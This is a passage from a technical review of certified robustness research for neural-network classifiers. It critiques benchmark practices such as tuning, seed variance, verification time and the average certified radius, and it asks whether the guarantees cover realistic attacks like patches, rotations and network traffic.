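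### Old methods with new tuning

Mao and colleagues put six certified training methods into one library, CTBENCH, and trained the same seven-layer network with each. They searched systematically for good settings and tested every network with the same verifier and time limit. They also corrected faults in earlier code for batch normalization, a step that rescales a layer's values by their mean and spread over a batch of training images. Some of that code used different means and spreads for different parts of the loss, so those parts were in effect computed on slightly different networks.

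The next table compares the published certified accuracy of IBP and MTL-IBP with the scores after this work.

| Setting | IBP, published | IBP, re-tuned | MTL-IBP, published | MTL-IBP, re-tuned | Lead, published | Lead, re-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.95% | 98.26% | 98.38% | 98.37% | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.10% | 93.80% | 93.62% | 93.90% | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.85% | 55.99% | 63.24% | 64.41% | 10.39 | 8.42 |
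| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.97% | 35.28% | 35.44% | 35.41% | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 17.87% | 19.82% | 26.09% | 27.73% | 8.22 | 7.91 |

After re-tuning, the best newer method's lead over IBP shrank in every setting. Leads of about half a point almost disappeared, but most of the lead remained on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet. Mao and colleagues also report the relative change on MNIST at 0.3, where IBP left 8.2% more images uncertified than the best newer method in the published results and 2.5% more after re-tuning. That 2.5% amounts to 15 images out of 10,000.

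In the one case that Mao and colleagues analyzed in detail, tuning seems to have mattered more than the corrected code. On MNIST at 0.3, IBP with its published settings scored 93.18% in the new library, compared with the published 93.10%, and tuning then raised it to 93.80%. They caution that the two effects can't be fully separated, because the corrected code allows settings that the old code did not. Still, the result is unsurprising, because a group with a new method has a strong reason to tune it and little reason to improve its competitors' settings.

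CTBENCH covers only the l-infinity norm. Mao and colleagues say that no scalable deterministic training method exists for other norms, but this claim overlooks Lipschitz networks. They suspect that unfair comparisons are also common in randomized smoothing, where papers differ in their networks, training and noise, but they did not test this.

### Two accuracies that trade off

The second audit, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, by Konstantin Kaulen, Hadar Shavit and Holger Hoos, criticizes comparing methods by a single network each. Most certified training methods have a setting that shifts the balance between clean and certified accuracy. In MTL-IBP, this setting is α, the weight of the IBP loss. As α falls from a high value, both accuracies rise at first, but past some point certified accuracy drops while clean accuracy keeps rising. Each method therefore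 produces a range of networks, and its designers choose which one to report.

Two of the networks that Kaulen and colleagues found for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 show the problem.

| Network | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| SABR | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% | 64.54% |

A leaderboard would rank MTL-IBP above SABR because MTL-IBP certifies 43 more images per 10,000, although SABR labels 209 more clean images correctly. Which network is better depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose an attacker alters a share p of the images and succeeds on every image without a certificate. Accuracy in percent is then 81.96 − 17.85p for SABR and 79.87 − 15.33p for MTL-IBP, so MTL-IBP is more accurate only if the attacker alters more than about 83% of the images.

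A rise in certified accuracy can also be just a move along the trade-off with clean accuracy. CTBENCH raised MTL-IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 by 1.2 points, but its clean accuracy fell by 1.3 points, from 80.11% to 78.82%. By contrast, the MTL-IBP network in the table above has higher certified and clean accuracy than the CTBENCH network.

Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare Pareto fronts. For each method and radius, they ran three automated searches of 100 trials each. Every trial trained a network with a different combination of 12 to 14 settings, such as the learning rate, the training schedule and the radius used in training. The search used a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next combination. To save time, it scored each network with quickly computed bounds, and only those on the resulting front went through complete verification.

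At 8/255, all four methods in the study contributed to the combined front, including plain IBP. The newer methods' main advantage at this radius had been clean accuracy, and much of that advantage came from poor tuning of IBP. In CTBENCH, MTL-IBP had 5.8 points more clean accuracy than IBP at about the same certified accuracy. In the new study, an IBP network with 52.59% clean and 35.09% certified accuracy is 1.6 points behind an MTL-IBP network in clean accuracy and 0.2 points behind in certified accuracy. IBP improved mainly because the search kept some of the ordinary loss on clean images in training, a term that later papers had dropped.

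At the small radii, only SABR and MTL-IBP appear on the combined fronts. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the older CROWN-IBP gained the most from the wider search, with 8.7 points more clean accuracy and 3.8 points more certified accuracy than in CTBENCH. Its certified accuracy was still over three points lower than that of the two newer methods. On TinyImageNet, SABR gained the most. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

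| Method | Published | CTBENCH | Pareto study |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 25.92 / 17.87 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 25.62 / 17.93 | 28.44 / 22.14 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 28.85 / 20.46 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP | 37.56 / 26.09 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

In CTBENCH, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy was 6.8 points higher than SABR's, but CTBENCH kept some of SABR's published settings and varied the rest within a narrow range. With a wider search, MTL-IBP's lead is 1.8 points, and SABR has the higher clean accuracy. An audit can therefore leave a method badly tuned too.

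Mao and colleagues stress that the lead of recent methods shrinks under fair tuning, while Kaulen and colleagues find that progress at small radii is larger than previously assumed. Both audits are consistent with a large gain at small radii and a very small one at 8/255. The new fronts may understate how well MTL-IBP can perform at 2/255, because the quick bounds that guided the search predicted final scores poorly there. Across ten MTL-IBP networks, the rank correlation between the quick score and the final one was only 0.33 at 2/255, compared with 0.98 at 8/255.

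### Tuning on the test images

Normally, researchers set aside part of the training images as a validation set, choose their settings on it and use the test images only once, at the end. According to Kaulen and colleagues, researchers in certified training commonly choose settings by their scores on the test images. Both audits also chose settings this way. Kaulen and colleagues call the practice "clearly problematic" and followed it only to keep their results comparable with earlier ones.

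The winner among many settings scores highest partly by chance, because some settings happen to suit these 10,000 images and lose their advantage on new ones. To measure this effect, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images as a validation set, then evaluated the chosen networks on the test set. At 2/255, the front tuned on the test set was better than the one tuned on the validation set for every method, along its whole length. At 8/255, it was better almost everywhere. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well certified networks perform on new images.

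If the final networks were trained on only the remaining 40,000 images, the smaller training set would also explain part of this gap. For Lipschitz networks, certified accuracy rises by about five points with each doubling of the training set. At that rate, training on a fifth fewer images would lower it by about 1.6 points. Retraining the networks with the chosen settings on all 50,000 images would separate the two effects.

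Tuning on the test set probably raises scores more than it changes their ranking, since nearly all groups do it. But it favours methods with many adjustable settings and groups that can run many trials, and both advantages have grown. Some of the small recent gains may therefore reflect more tuning on the same 10,000 images.

### Differences between training runs

Two training runs with identical settings produce different networks, because the initial weights and the order of the images are random. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds. All had a test accuracy of about 99.5%. They ran a leading verifier on the first 100 test images, with five minutes per image. At an l-infinity radius of 0.007, certified accuracy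 averaged 54.3% across the networks, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

Le and Cao compare this figure with the largest gains reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, which range from 2.0 to 9.9 points, and conclude that such results are probably unconvincing. The comparison is misleading because their networks had ordinary training, which did nothing to make them easy to verify. The radius also lies on a very steep part of the curve, where the average falls from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so a slight difference in the radius to which a network can be certified determines whether most images pass or fail. The customary MNIST radii of 0.1 and 0.3 are 14 and 43 times as large as the one they used.

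Networks produced by certified training vary much less. Mao and colleagues trained each method with three seeds, and on MNIST no standard deviation exceeded 0.21 points. The next table gives the averages and standard deviations of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Method | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 55.32% ± 0.68 | 34.99% ± 0.28 |
| CROWN-IBP | 56.69% ± 0.58 | 32.49% ± 0.18 |
| SABR | 63.62% ± 0.22 | 34.97% ± 0.62 |
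| TAPS | 61.37% ± 0.09 | 34.89% ± 0.40 |
| STAPS | 63.96% ± 0.27 | 35.32% ± 0.25 |
| MTL-IBP | 64.00% ± 0.37 | 35.23% ± 0.18 |

Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but 0.4 points is a reasonable typical value. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of almost 0.6 points, so a new method should lead by about 1.1 points before a reader takes the lead seriously.

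At 2/255, the 6.5-point gain from attacks on hidden layers in 2020 passes this test easily, and so does SABR's 2.3-point gain in 2023. CC-IBP's 0.9-point gain in 2024 is borderline. The later gains, of 0.2 to 0.6 points each, fail the test individually, although the total gain of 2.2 points from SABR to AD-CERT passes it. Averaging over several runs can establish smaller differences. De Palma, for example, used six runs per method to establish CC-Dist's 0.9-point gain over CC-IBP. In the table above, however, MTL-IBP leads SABR by only 0.4 points, too little to rank them with three runs each.

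At 8/255, the record has risen by only 0.9 points since 2021, so even the total gain may not be real progress. The best three-run average, from STAPS, is 0.3 points higher than plain IBP's. The gains on TinyImageNet are not in doubt, because MTL-IBP's average is 7.6 points higher than IBP's and both standard deviations are about 0.2.

Selective reporting makes small leads even less reliable. According to Mao and colleagues, the results in the literature are the best of three seeds. The best of three runs is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.3 points here. CTBENCH uses one fixed seed for all methods, but its headline figures of 55.99% for IBP and 64.41% for MTL-IBP are still 0.7 and 0.4 points above the averages in the table.

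The Pareto study has the same weakness, since each of its 300 trials trained only one network, which could enter the front by chance. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the chosen settings with three seeds, some were worse than others on both accuracies. The standard deviation was at most 0.5 points, and they count only differences larger than that as significant. By this standard, their 2.9-point gain on TinyImageNet is a new record, but their 64.54% at 2/255 is not, since CTBENCH reached 64.41%.

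Regardless of their experiment, Le and Cao are right that none of the 11 papers, which include recent work by Lai and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, reported a confidence interval. Readers therefore have no direct way to judge the smaller improvements in the l2 record of Lipschitz networks.

### Time for verification

Both audits allowed the verifier up to 1,000 seconds per image. The next table uses figures from Mao and colleagues to show how much the scores at 2/255 depend on verification effort. The first two columns use fast bounds, and the third uses complete verification.

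| Training method | IBP bounds | CROWN-IBP bounds | Complete verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

The order of the methods reverses from the first column to the last. For someone who needs a certificate within a fraction of a second, the best choice is the network that ranks last on the leaderboard. Complete verification of the MTL-IBP network took 75 hours on one graphics card, over seven times as long as its training.

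The choice between leading verifiers matters much less than the time limit. Mao and colleagues ran two of them, MN-BaB and Oval, on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Both certified the same 6,436 of the 10,000 images, and they disagreed on only 15.

A comparison of training methods does not need the full 1,000-second limit. Kaulen and colleagues found that a limit of 100 seconds preserved the CIFAR-10 fronts, apart from a few networks, while TinyImageNet needed 250 seconds. They describe the reduction in verification time on CIFAR-10 as more than tenfold, but their totals at 2/255 imply a factor of six to seven, from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. Longer limits still raise the scores somewhat, so a group that wants a record has a reason to use them. Kaulen and colleagues would prefer the field to aim for networks that are quick to verify.

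CTBENCH compares training methods using a fixed verifier, while the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares verifiers on fixed networks. In VNN-COMP, a tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer and gets nothing if it runs out of time (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

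The 2026 competition had a benchmark called "challenging certified training", with six networks and 60 problems. It was in the regular track, where a benchmark is included only if at least half of the participating teams vote for it. The time limits add up to six hours, an average of six minutes per problem, which is about a third of what the audits allowed.

Better verifiers could raise the scores of existing networks, and verifiers may be getting easier to write. Alpha-beta-CROWN won in 2026, but Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second. For the MTL-IBP network at 2/255, however, a better verifier could add at most 3.3 points.

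### The average certified radius

Papers on randomized smoothing often report the average certified radius (ACR), which is the mean certified radius over the test set, with misclassified images counted as zero. Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 smoothing papers from four leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of them customized the base classifier and claimed the best results so far. Seven of those based the claim on ACR and did not have higher certified accuracy at every radius.

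Sun and colleagues prove that a useless classifier can have an ACR as high as one likes. The proof takes three steps:

1. In a test set with K classes, the most common class makes up at least 1/K of the images. Let the classifier give every input that label.
2. All votes on these images are then unanimous and correct. With N votes, noise level σ and an error rate of α, each image gets the largest possible radius, σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).
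3. The ACR is therefore at least σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N))/K. As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and the radius grows without limit.

In practice, a constant classifier's ACR grows extremely slowly with the number of votes. With ten equally common classes, σ = 1 and the usual 100,000 votes per image, its ACR is 0.38, below the 0.53 from plain training on noisy images. It would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ votes per image to reach 0.844, the best CIFAR-10 score at this noise level. The theorem therefore does not mean that any published record comes from a trivial classifier.

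With fewer classes, however, the flaw appears at ordinary numbers of votes. Suppose two classes are equally common and σ is 1. One classifier gives every image the same label and is right half the time. The other labels every image correctly, with 90% of the votes. The first three rows below come from Sun and colleagues, and the last follows from the same formulas.

| Votes per image | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, accurate classifier |
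|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

The ranking changes twice as the number of votes increases, and the useless classifier ends up far ahead. This happens because Φ⁻¹ rises ever more steeply as the vote share approaches 100%. At σ = 1, raising an easy image from 99% to 99.9% of the votes adds 0.76 to its radius. A hard image would have to go from no votes to about 78% to add as much, and the first 50% would add nothing.

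Training methods have come to reflect this incentive. Sun and colleagues measured the average gradient size for easy images, which the network labels correctly in more than half of their noisy copies, and for hard images. With plain training on noise at σ = 0.5, hard images had gradients about twice as large as easy ones, as expected, since the network has more to learn from them. With CAT-RS, a 2023 method that had the best ACR, easy images had gradients four times as large as hard ones.

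### A record that neglects hard images

Sun and colleagues made three changes to plain training to test whether neglecting hard images could produce the published gains. Partway through, they permanently discarded the training images that the network rarely labelled correctly under noise. They then trained more often on the images with large estimated radii. Finally, they replaced random noise with noise of the same length that made the images harder for the network to classify.

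| Noise level σ | Training images kept | ACR, plain training | ACR, CAT-RS | ACR, neglecting hard images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 91% | 0.486 | 0.562 | 0.564 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.562 | 0.757 | 0.760 |
| 1 | 58% | 0.534 | 0.815 | 0.844 |

The modified training had the highest ACR on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels, even though it discarded 42% of the training images at the highest one. On ImageNet, it achieved 85% to 97% of the best methods' gain over plain training. On CIFAR-10, however, only the lead at the highest noise level, σ = 1, is real. The leads at the two lower levels would fail the seed test, because the averages over three runs were 0.561 ± 0.002 and 0.759 ± 0.001, practically the same as those of CAT-RS.

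This experiment does not show that the gains in ACR were illusory. At σ = 1, the modified training certified 20.6% of the test images at radius 2, compared with 6.0% for plain training, and these certificates are valid. However, clean accuracy fell from 51.5% to 42.0%, which the ACR does not reflect. Discarding hard images is also not always harmful. At σ = 0.25, that step alone lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 points and raised certified accuracy by 2.6 to 4.4 points at the three larger radii tested. Most of the loss of clean accuracy at this noise level came from the harder noise.

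Sun and colleagues recommend replacing the ACR with the distribution of vote shares, which gives the proportion of test images on which the correct class wins at least 50%, 51% and so on up to 100% of the noisy copies. Anyone can then calculate certified accuracy for another radius or number of votes without running the network. For example, a user with a small device may want to certify a radius of 0.5 at σ = 1 with only 100 votes and an error rate of 1%. An image then needs a true vote share of about 81%. The modified network reaches that share on 31.6% of the images, which is therefore its expected certified accuracy.

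By this standard, one classifier is better than another only if it has more images above the threshold at every vote share from 50% upwards, so in many pairs neither is better. At σ = 0.5, the record-setting network is the worst of all those tested at vote shares below 75% and the best only at high ones.

### What a score at a fixed radius avoids and shares

Certified accuracy at a fixed radius, the number used in the leaderboards, avoids the worst fault of the ACR. Each image counts as one or zero, so a huge radius on one image can't make up for failures on many others. A constant classifier scores 10% on CIFAR-10 no matter how many votes it gets. The number of votes also has little effect on the score unless the radius is close to the largest that sampling can certify.

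But a fixed radius gives the same incentive to neglect hard images. At radius 1 with σ = 0.5, a certificate requires 97.7% of the votes, so an image with 97% of the votes for its correct label counts the same as an image with none. Training therefore can't raise the score by improving the vote on images that stay below this threshold. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, the network that neglects hard images has the highest certified accuracy at this noise level and radius, 38.9%, followed by CAT-RS with 38.5%, while plain training has 23.7%. Their clean accuracies are in the opposite order, at 59.3%, 62.3% and 68.7% respectively. The deterministic scores have the same problem, since an image without a certificate counts as zero whether or not the network labels it correctly.

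The remedies differ greatly in how much computation they need. Certification by sampling already produces the vote shares, so publishing their distribution takes no extra computation. Choosing settings on a validation set doesn't either, but it leaves fewer images for training. Averaging over three seeds triples the computation for the final training and verification. Pareto fronts need the most. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the search and verification took Kaulen and colleagues about 1,550 hours on a current graphics processor. They concede that such requirements could restrict the field to groups with large computing resources, though a limit of 100 seconds per image would cut the total to about 450 hours.

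## Whether the guarantees bear on realistic attacks

Even a carefully measured score applies only to an attacker who receives a randomly chosen image and must keep any changes within a small norm ball. People who want to fool a classifier usually have more freedom.

### Attackers outside the norm ball

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found these same rules in more than fifty papers on defences. They then looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make their changes undetectable, and found no convincing case. Attackers with looser constraints were easy to find:

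- Some only have to preserve the content. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers put up with it.
- Some only have to avoid suspicion. A banned visitor can walk past a face-recognition camera in any disguise that the guards accept as a normal face.
- Some have to deliver a payload. Spam must carry its advertisement and malware must still run, but the author can write either from scratch.
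- Some have no constraint at all, such as a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone.

Papers on defences often motivate their work with a faintly altered stop sign that fools a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over or putting a bag over it is easier, needs no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. A car has to cope with missing signs anyway. The norm of a change is also a poor measure of whether people notice it. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most images it is a large change in every norm.

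They also describe an attacker who submits unmodified natural images until the classifier gets one wrong. Defences that lower clean accuracy make this easier. The next table shows the effect on CIFAR-10 for the ordinary seven-layer network from the benchmark by Mao and colleagues and two networks of the same type that Ladner and colleagues list in their report on the 2026 verification competition. The network for 2/255 certifies about one point more than AD-CERT, so its result is also the best so far from bound-propagation training.

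| Network | Clean | Certified | Natural images per error | Worth using if attackers alter more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.27% | about 0% | 11.5 | – |
| MTL-IBP, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.1 | 10% of images |
| MTL-IBP, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 2.3 | 49% of images |

The last column assumes that attackers stay within the radius and always succeed against the ordinary network and against images without a certificate. Under these assumptions, the network for 2/255 is worth using in a moderately hostile setting, while the network for 8/255 is worth using only if about half of all images come from an attacker.

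### The norm ball as a first case

The main reply to this criticism is that nobody meant the norm ball as a model of real attackers. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy intended it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems. The ball also avoids a practical difficulty. Researchers can't label every possible image, but an image very close to a labelled one should have the same label. (At the larger MNIST radii, as Tramèr and colleagues showed, even this fails.)

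Goodfellow was also a co-author of the critical paper and disagrees with parts of it in signed notes. In his view, the number of errors a classifier makes matters less for security than whether an attacker can easily find them, repeat them and use them against other models. Optimizing only for clean accuracy assumes there is never an attacker, while optimizing only for accuracy on attacked images assumes there always is. He also defends research on small perturbations as basic science that may help security later.

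The norm ball has proved useful for testing methods. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that later attacks had shown to be weaker than reported, and a valid certificate can't fail in that way. The known failures of certificates come from rounding errors and faulty formulas, which are easier to find and repair. Fixing the norm and radius also let researchers see that progress at 8/255 had almost stopped, which a collection of different threat models would have hidden.

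The hope that a solution would carry over beyond the norm ball has fared worse. Gilmer and colleagues observed in 2018 that the best defences were trained directly on the norm ball and did not seem to help against other threats. They tested an MNIST network that was adversarially trained at an l-infinity radius of 0.3 and that no attack had broken within that radius. When the attacker could change the background freely but had to leave the digit clear, the network misclassified every image. Drawing a random line across the image also caused an error, after a median of six attempts, and required no knowledge of the network. The network had no certificates, but a certificate at 0.3 would not have covered these changes.

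### Transfer to corrupted images and other norms

Certified training could still make a network more robust where its certificates do not apply. Mao and colleagues tested this on MNIST-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the MNIST test set. The networks had seen none of them in training. Certified training improved on ordinary training for most corruptions, but not for increased brightness, where adversarial training also failed. The effect was usually large, whether it helped or hurt. Certified training did particularly well on images reduced to their edges, while adversarial training did better on images with an added stripe.

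A network's rank in certified accuracy poorly predicted its rank on corrupted images, and the training radius made little difference in most cases. Someone who needs a classifier for blurred or badly lit photographs therefore can't use the leaderboard to choose one.

Mao and colleagues report similar results on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but their measure favors certified networks on that dataset. They divide accuracy on corrupted images by clean accuracy, so if two networks are equally accurate on corrupted images, the one with lower clean accuracy scores higher. Suppose a certified network with a clean accuracy of 54% keeps 95% of it under some corruption, and an ordinary network with a clean accuracy of 91% keeps only 60%. The certified network scores much higher, but the ordinary one labels more of the corrupted images correctly, 55% against 51%. This hardly matters on MNIST, because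 all the networks have a clean accuracy above 98%.

Guarantees also transfer badly from one norm to another. Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, trained CIFAR-10 networks for one norm or for several and certified each network in three norms, at radii of 8/255 for l-infinity, 0.5 for l2 and 1.0 for l1. The last column shows how many images were certified in all three.

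| Training | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABR for l-infinity | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| SABR adapted to l2 | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| Both norms, from scratch | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 26.3% |
| Both norms, by fine-tuning | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 29.3% |

The zero in the second row is expected, because an l2 certificate would need a radius of 1.74 to cover changes of up to 8/255 in every colour value. The first row shows the reverse problem, since an attacker with an l2 budget of 0.5 can change one colour value by half of its full range, far more than the 8/255 the network was trained to resist.

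Training for both norms raises the share of images with all three certificates from 3.5% to 29.3%. The fine-tuned network that achieves this loses almost 12 points of clean accuracy and 6 points in the l-infinity norm. The network trained from scratch loses only about two points in each and has nearly the same protection, so the norms conflict less than the single-norm networks suggest. A leaderboard with a separate list for each norm gives researchers no reason to train such a network, because it would rank below networks trained for a single norm in every list.

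(The 56.5% in the l2 column needs a separate check. It is higher than LipNeXt's 55.8% at a radius of 0.42, although the radius is larger and the network has only seven layers. If it holds up, it changes the deterministic l2 record.)

### Certificates for wrong labels

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that even when attackers stay within the norm ball, a stable label can be wrong and a certificate does not show whether somebody has already altered the input.

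Suppose a system receives an image and computes a certified radius of 0.5. If an attacker altered the original by less than 0.5, the original lies within that radius, so the network would have given it the same label and the attack did not change the result. The certificate gives no guarantee about the original if the change was larger, and the system can't measure the change because it doesn't have the original. A certificate is therefore useful to someone who has an independent reason to believe attackers are limited to small changes.

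It also follows that an attack that changes a label must be larger than the certified radius of the altered image. Large perturbations need not look suspicious, however. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) describes large, smooth changes that left images looking natural. The classifiers mislabelled the altered images and still issued certificates for them. The next table compares the average certified radii of ordinary and altered images under randomized smoothing.

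| Noise level σ | CIFAR-10, natural | CIFAR-10, altered | ImageNet, natural | ImageNet, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 | not tested | not tested |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the altered images had larger certified radii on average than the natural ones at every noise level, so a filter that accepted only images with large radii would have favoured the attacker's images. On ImageNet the results were mixed, perhaps partly because the search covered only ten of the 999 wrong classes. Ghiasi and colleagues' attack also worked against a CROWN-IBP network, so the problem is not specific to smoothing. All of these certificates were technically correct, since the classifier gave the same label to every image within the stated radius.

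Certified accuracy hides this problem because it counts only certificates for correct predictions, which researchers identify using the true labels. A deployed system has no true labels, so it issues certificates for right and wrong predictions alike. Cullen and colleagues describe a classifier that returns the same class for every input with 75% of the votes. With σ = 0.5, it certifies a radius of 0.34 for every input. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%, but a user would see a certificate on every image.

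Such a user would learn more from the share of certified labels that are correct. In the table of ten imaginary images at the start, the verifier proves five labels stable and four of those are correct, so this share is 80%, while certified accuracy is 40%. Researchers could report both numbers from the same test run. Neither number covers images that an attacker has altered by more than the radius.

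Cullen and colleagues conclude that certificates may currently provide "more security theater than actual security". They argue that users can rely only on learning that an input has no certificate. They would also show certificates only to trusted people, because *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) showed that attackers can use them to search for adversarial examples more efficiently. They answer the objection that a partial improvement is still an improvement by arguing that users who feel safe may neglect other precautions.

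The logical part of this argument is sound. The claim about users is more speculative because it rests on a comparison with differential privacy, where companies can use formal guarantees as advertising, rather than on observations of people who use certified classifiers. The argument is also weaker for systems in which something other than the attacker's own choice limits the size of the change.

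### Adversarial patches

Researchers have built certificates for several more realistic threats. The most developed are for adversarial patches, which an attacker could print and stick onto an object. The attacker may change anything inside a small rectangle, placed anywhere in the image, but nothing outside it.

PatchCleanser, a method from 2022, hides parts of the image behind masks. It chooses a set of masks such that at least one covers the patch completely, wherever it is. To certify an image, it checks that the network labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. If an attacker later adds a patch, classification works as follows:

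1. The network classifies the image once with each mask. If all the labels agree, they are correct, because one of the masks covers the patch and removes the attacker's influence.
2. If a mask gives a different label from the majority, the network classifies the image again with that mask and each possible second mask.
3. A mask that leaves the patch visible and produces a wrong label will then contradict itself, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct label. A mask that covers the patch gives the correct label whatever the second mask is.

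In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) calculate how many masks this takes. An image L pixels wide, with a patch p pixels wide and masks M pixels wide, needs at least L/(M − p) masks in each direction, rounded up. A 224-pixel image with a 32-pixel patch and 70-pixel masks therefore needs six in each direction, or 36 in total. These form 666 different pairs, counting each mask paired with itself. CertMask avoids the second round by covering every possible patch position several times, and it certifies up to 13.4 percentage points more images than PatchCleanser.

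*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser has a clean accuracy of 83.9% on ImageNet and certifies 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. DensePure certifies a similar share, 67.0%, at an l2 radius of 1, but the permitted changes are very different. Changing all of the roughly 1,000 pixels in such a patch from black to white is a change of l2 length 55. The patch certificate does not cover any change outside the patch, even one of a single brightness step.

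PatchCleanser's certified accuracy depends heavily on how the network was trained. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied the method to German traffic signs, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. With normal training, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of the images with one network and 4.8% with another, because the networks misread partly hidden signs. After training on masked images, the figures rose to 53.5% and 60.0%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points. The test used 2,000 images, one training run per setting and only digital patches.

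A certificate for a real sticker would need further assumptions. The method requires a known maximum patch size, and the patch grows in the image as a camera approaches the sign. The certificate holds for any content inside the patch, so changing light on the sticker is not a problem. But each new view of the sign is a new image that needs its own certificate.

Most of the techniques from the norm-ball tables were of little use against patches. Jiang and colleagues used bound propagation to certify their CIFAR-10 networks against patches of 2 by 2 pixels, which cover only 0.4% of the image. They could certify none of the images for networks trained for a single norm, and 16.0% for the best multi-norm network. Masking works better because it needs no bounds and, like randomized smoothing, treats the network as a black box.

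Patch certificates also have the problem that Cullen and colleagues describe, because they usually start from a clean image. *MRCert* (2026) develops certificates for images that may already contain a patch when the system receives them.

### Rotations and camera movement

Bound propagation extends better to geometric changes. A rotation alters almost every pixel, often by a large amount, but the angle alone determines the change. A verifier can divide the range of angles into short intervals, bound each pixel's value within each interval, and propagate those bounds through the network as usual.

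Jiang and colleagues certified their CIFAR-10 networks in this way, although the networks had trained only on norm balls.

| Training | Rotation up to 10° | Rotation up to 2° and shear up to 2% | Four small changes combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 27.8% | 33.2% | 23.3% |
| l2 | 36.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Both norms, weighted sum of losses | 35.0% | 41.4% | 28.2% |

The last column combines rotation by up to 1°, scaling by up to 1%, a contrast change of up to 1% and a tiny change in brightness. The multi-norm network has the best average, so training for several norms has some general benefit. The network trained for l2 scores highest on rotation alone but fails completely when several changes are combined, so a single score is again a poor guide.

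These ranges are still modest. Most people would barely notice a rotation of 2°, and a photographer can easily tilt a camera by 10°. The limits are much tighter for camera movement in a real room. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark in which a camera films indoor objects and the verifier has to prove that the label stays the same while the camera moves. The camera can move about a hundredth of a millimetre or turn 0.00025°, which is far less than a robot's camera shakes.

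### Network traffic and malware

Randomized smoothing has carried over to network security almost unchanged. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, certifies language models that classify network connections as attacks or not, based on descriptions of measurements such as packet sizes, port numbers and time intervals. An attacker can set some of these measurements directly, while others depend on the server or the network. Li adds noise only to the ones the attacker controls and then applies the theorem of Cohen and colleagues.

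Restricting the attacker to controllable features nearly removes the dimension penalty that makes smoothing weak at large l-infinity radii on images. In one dataset with 14 controllable features, and all features scaled to between 0 and 1, an l2 radius of 0.19 is enough to cover an l-infinity budget of 0.05. The same budget on an ImageNet picture would require a radius of 19.

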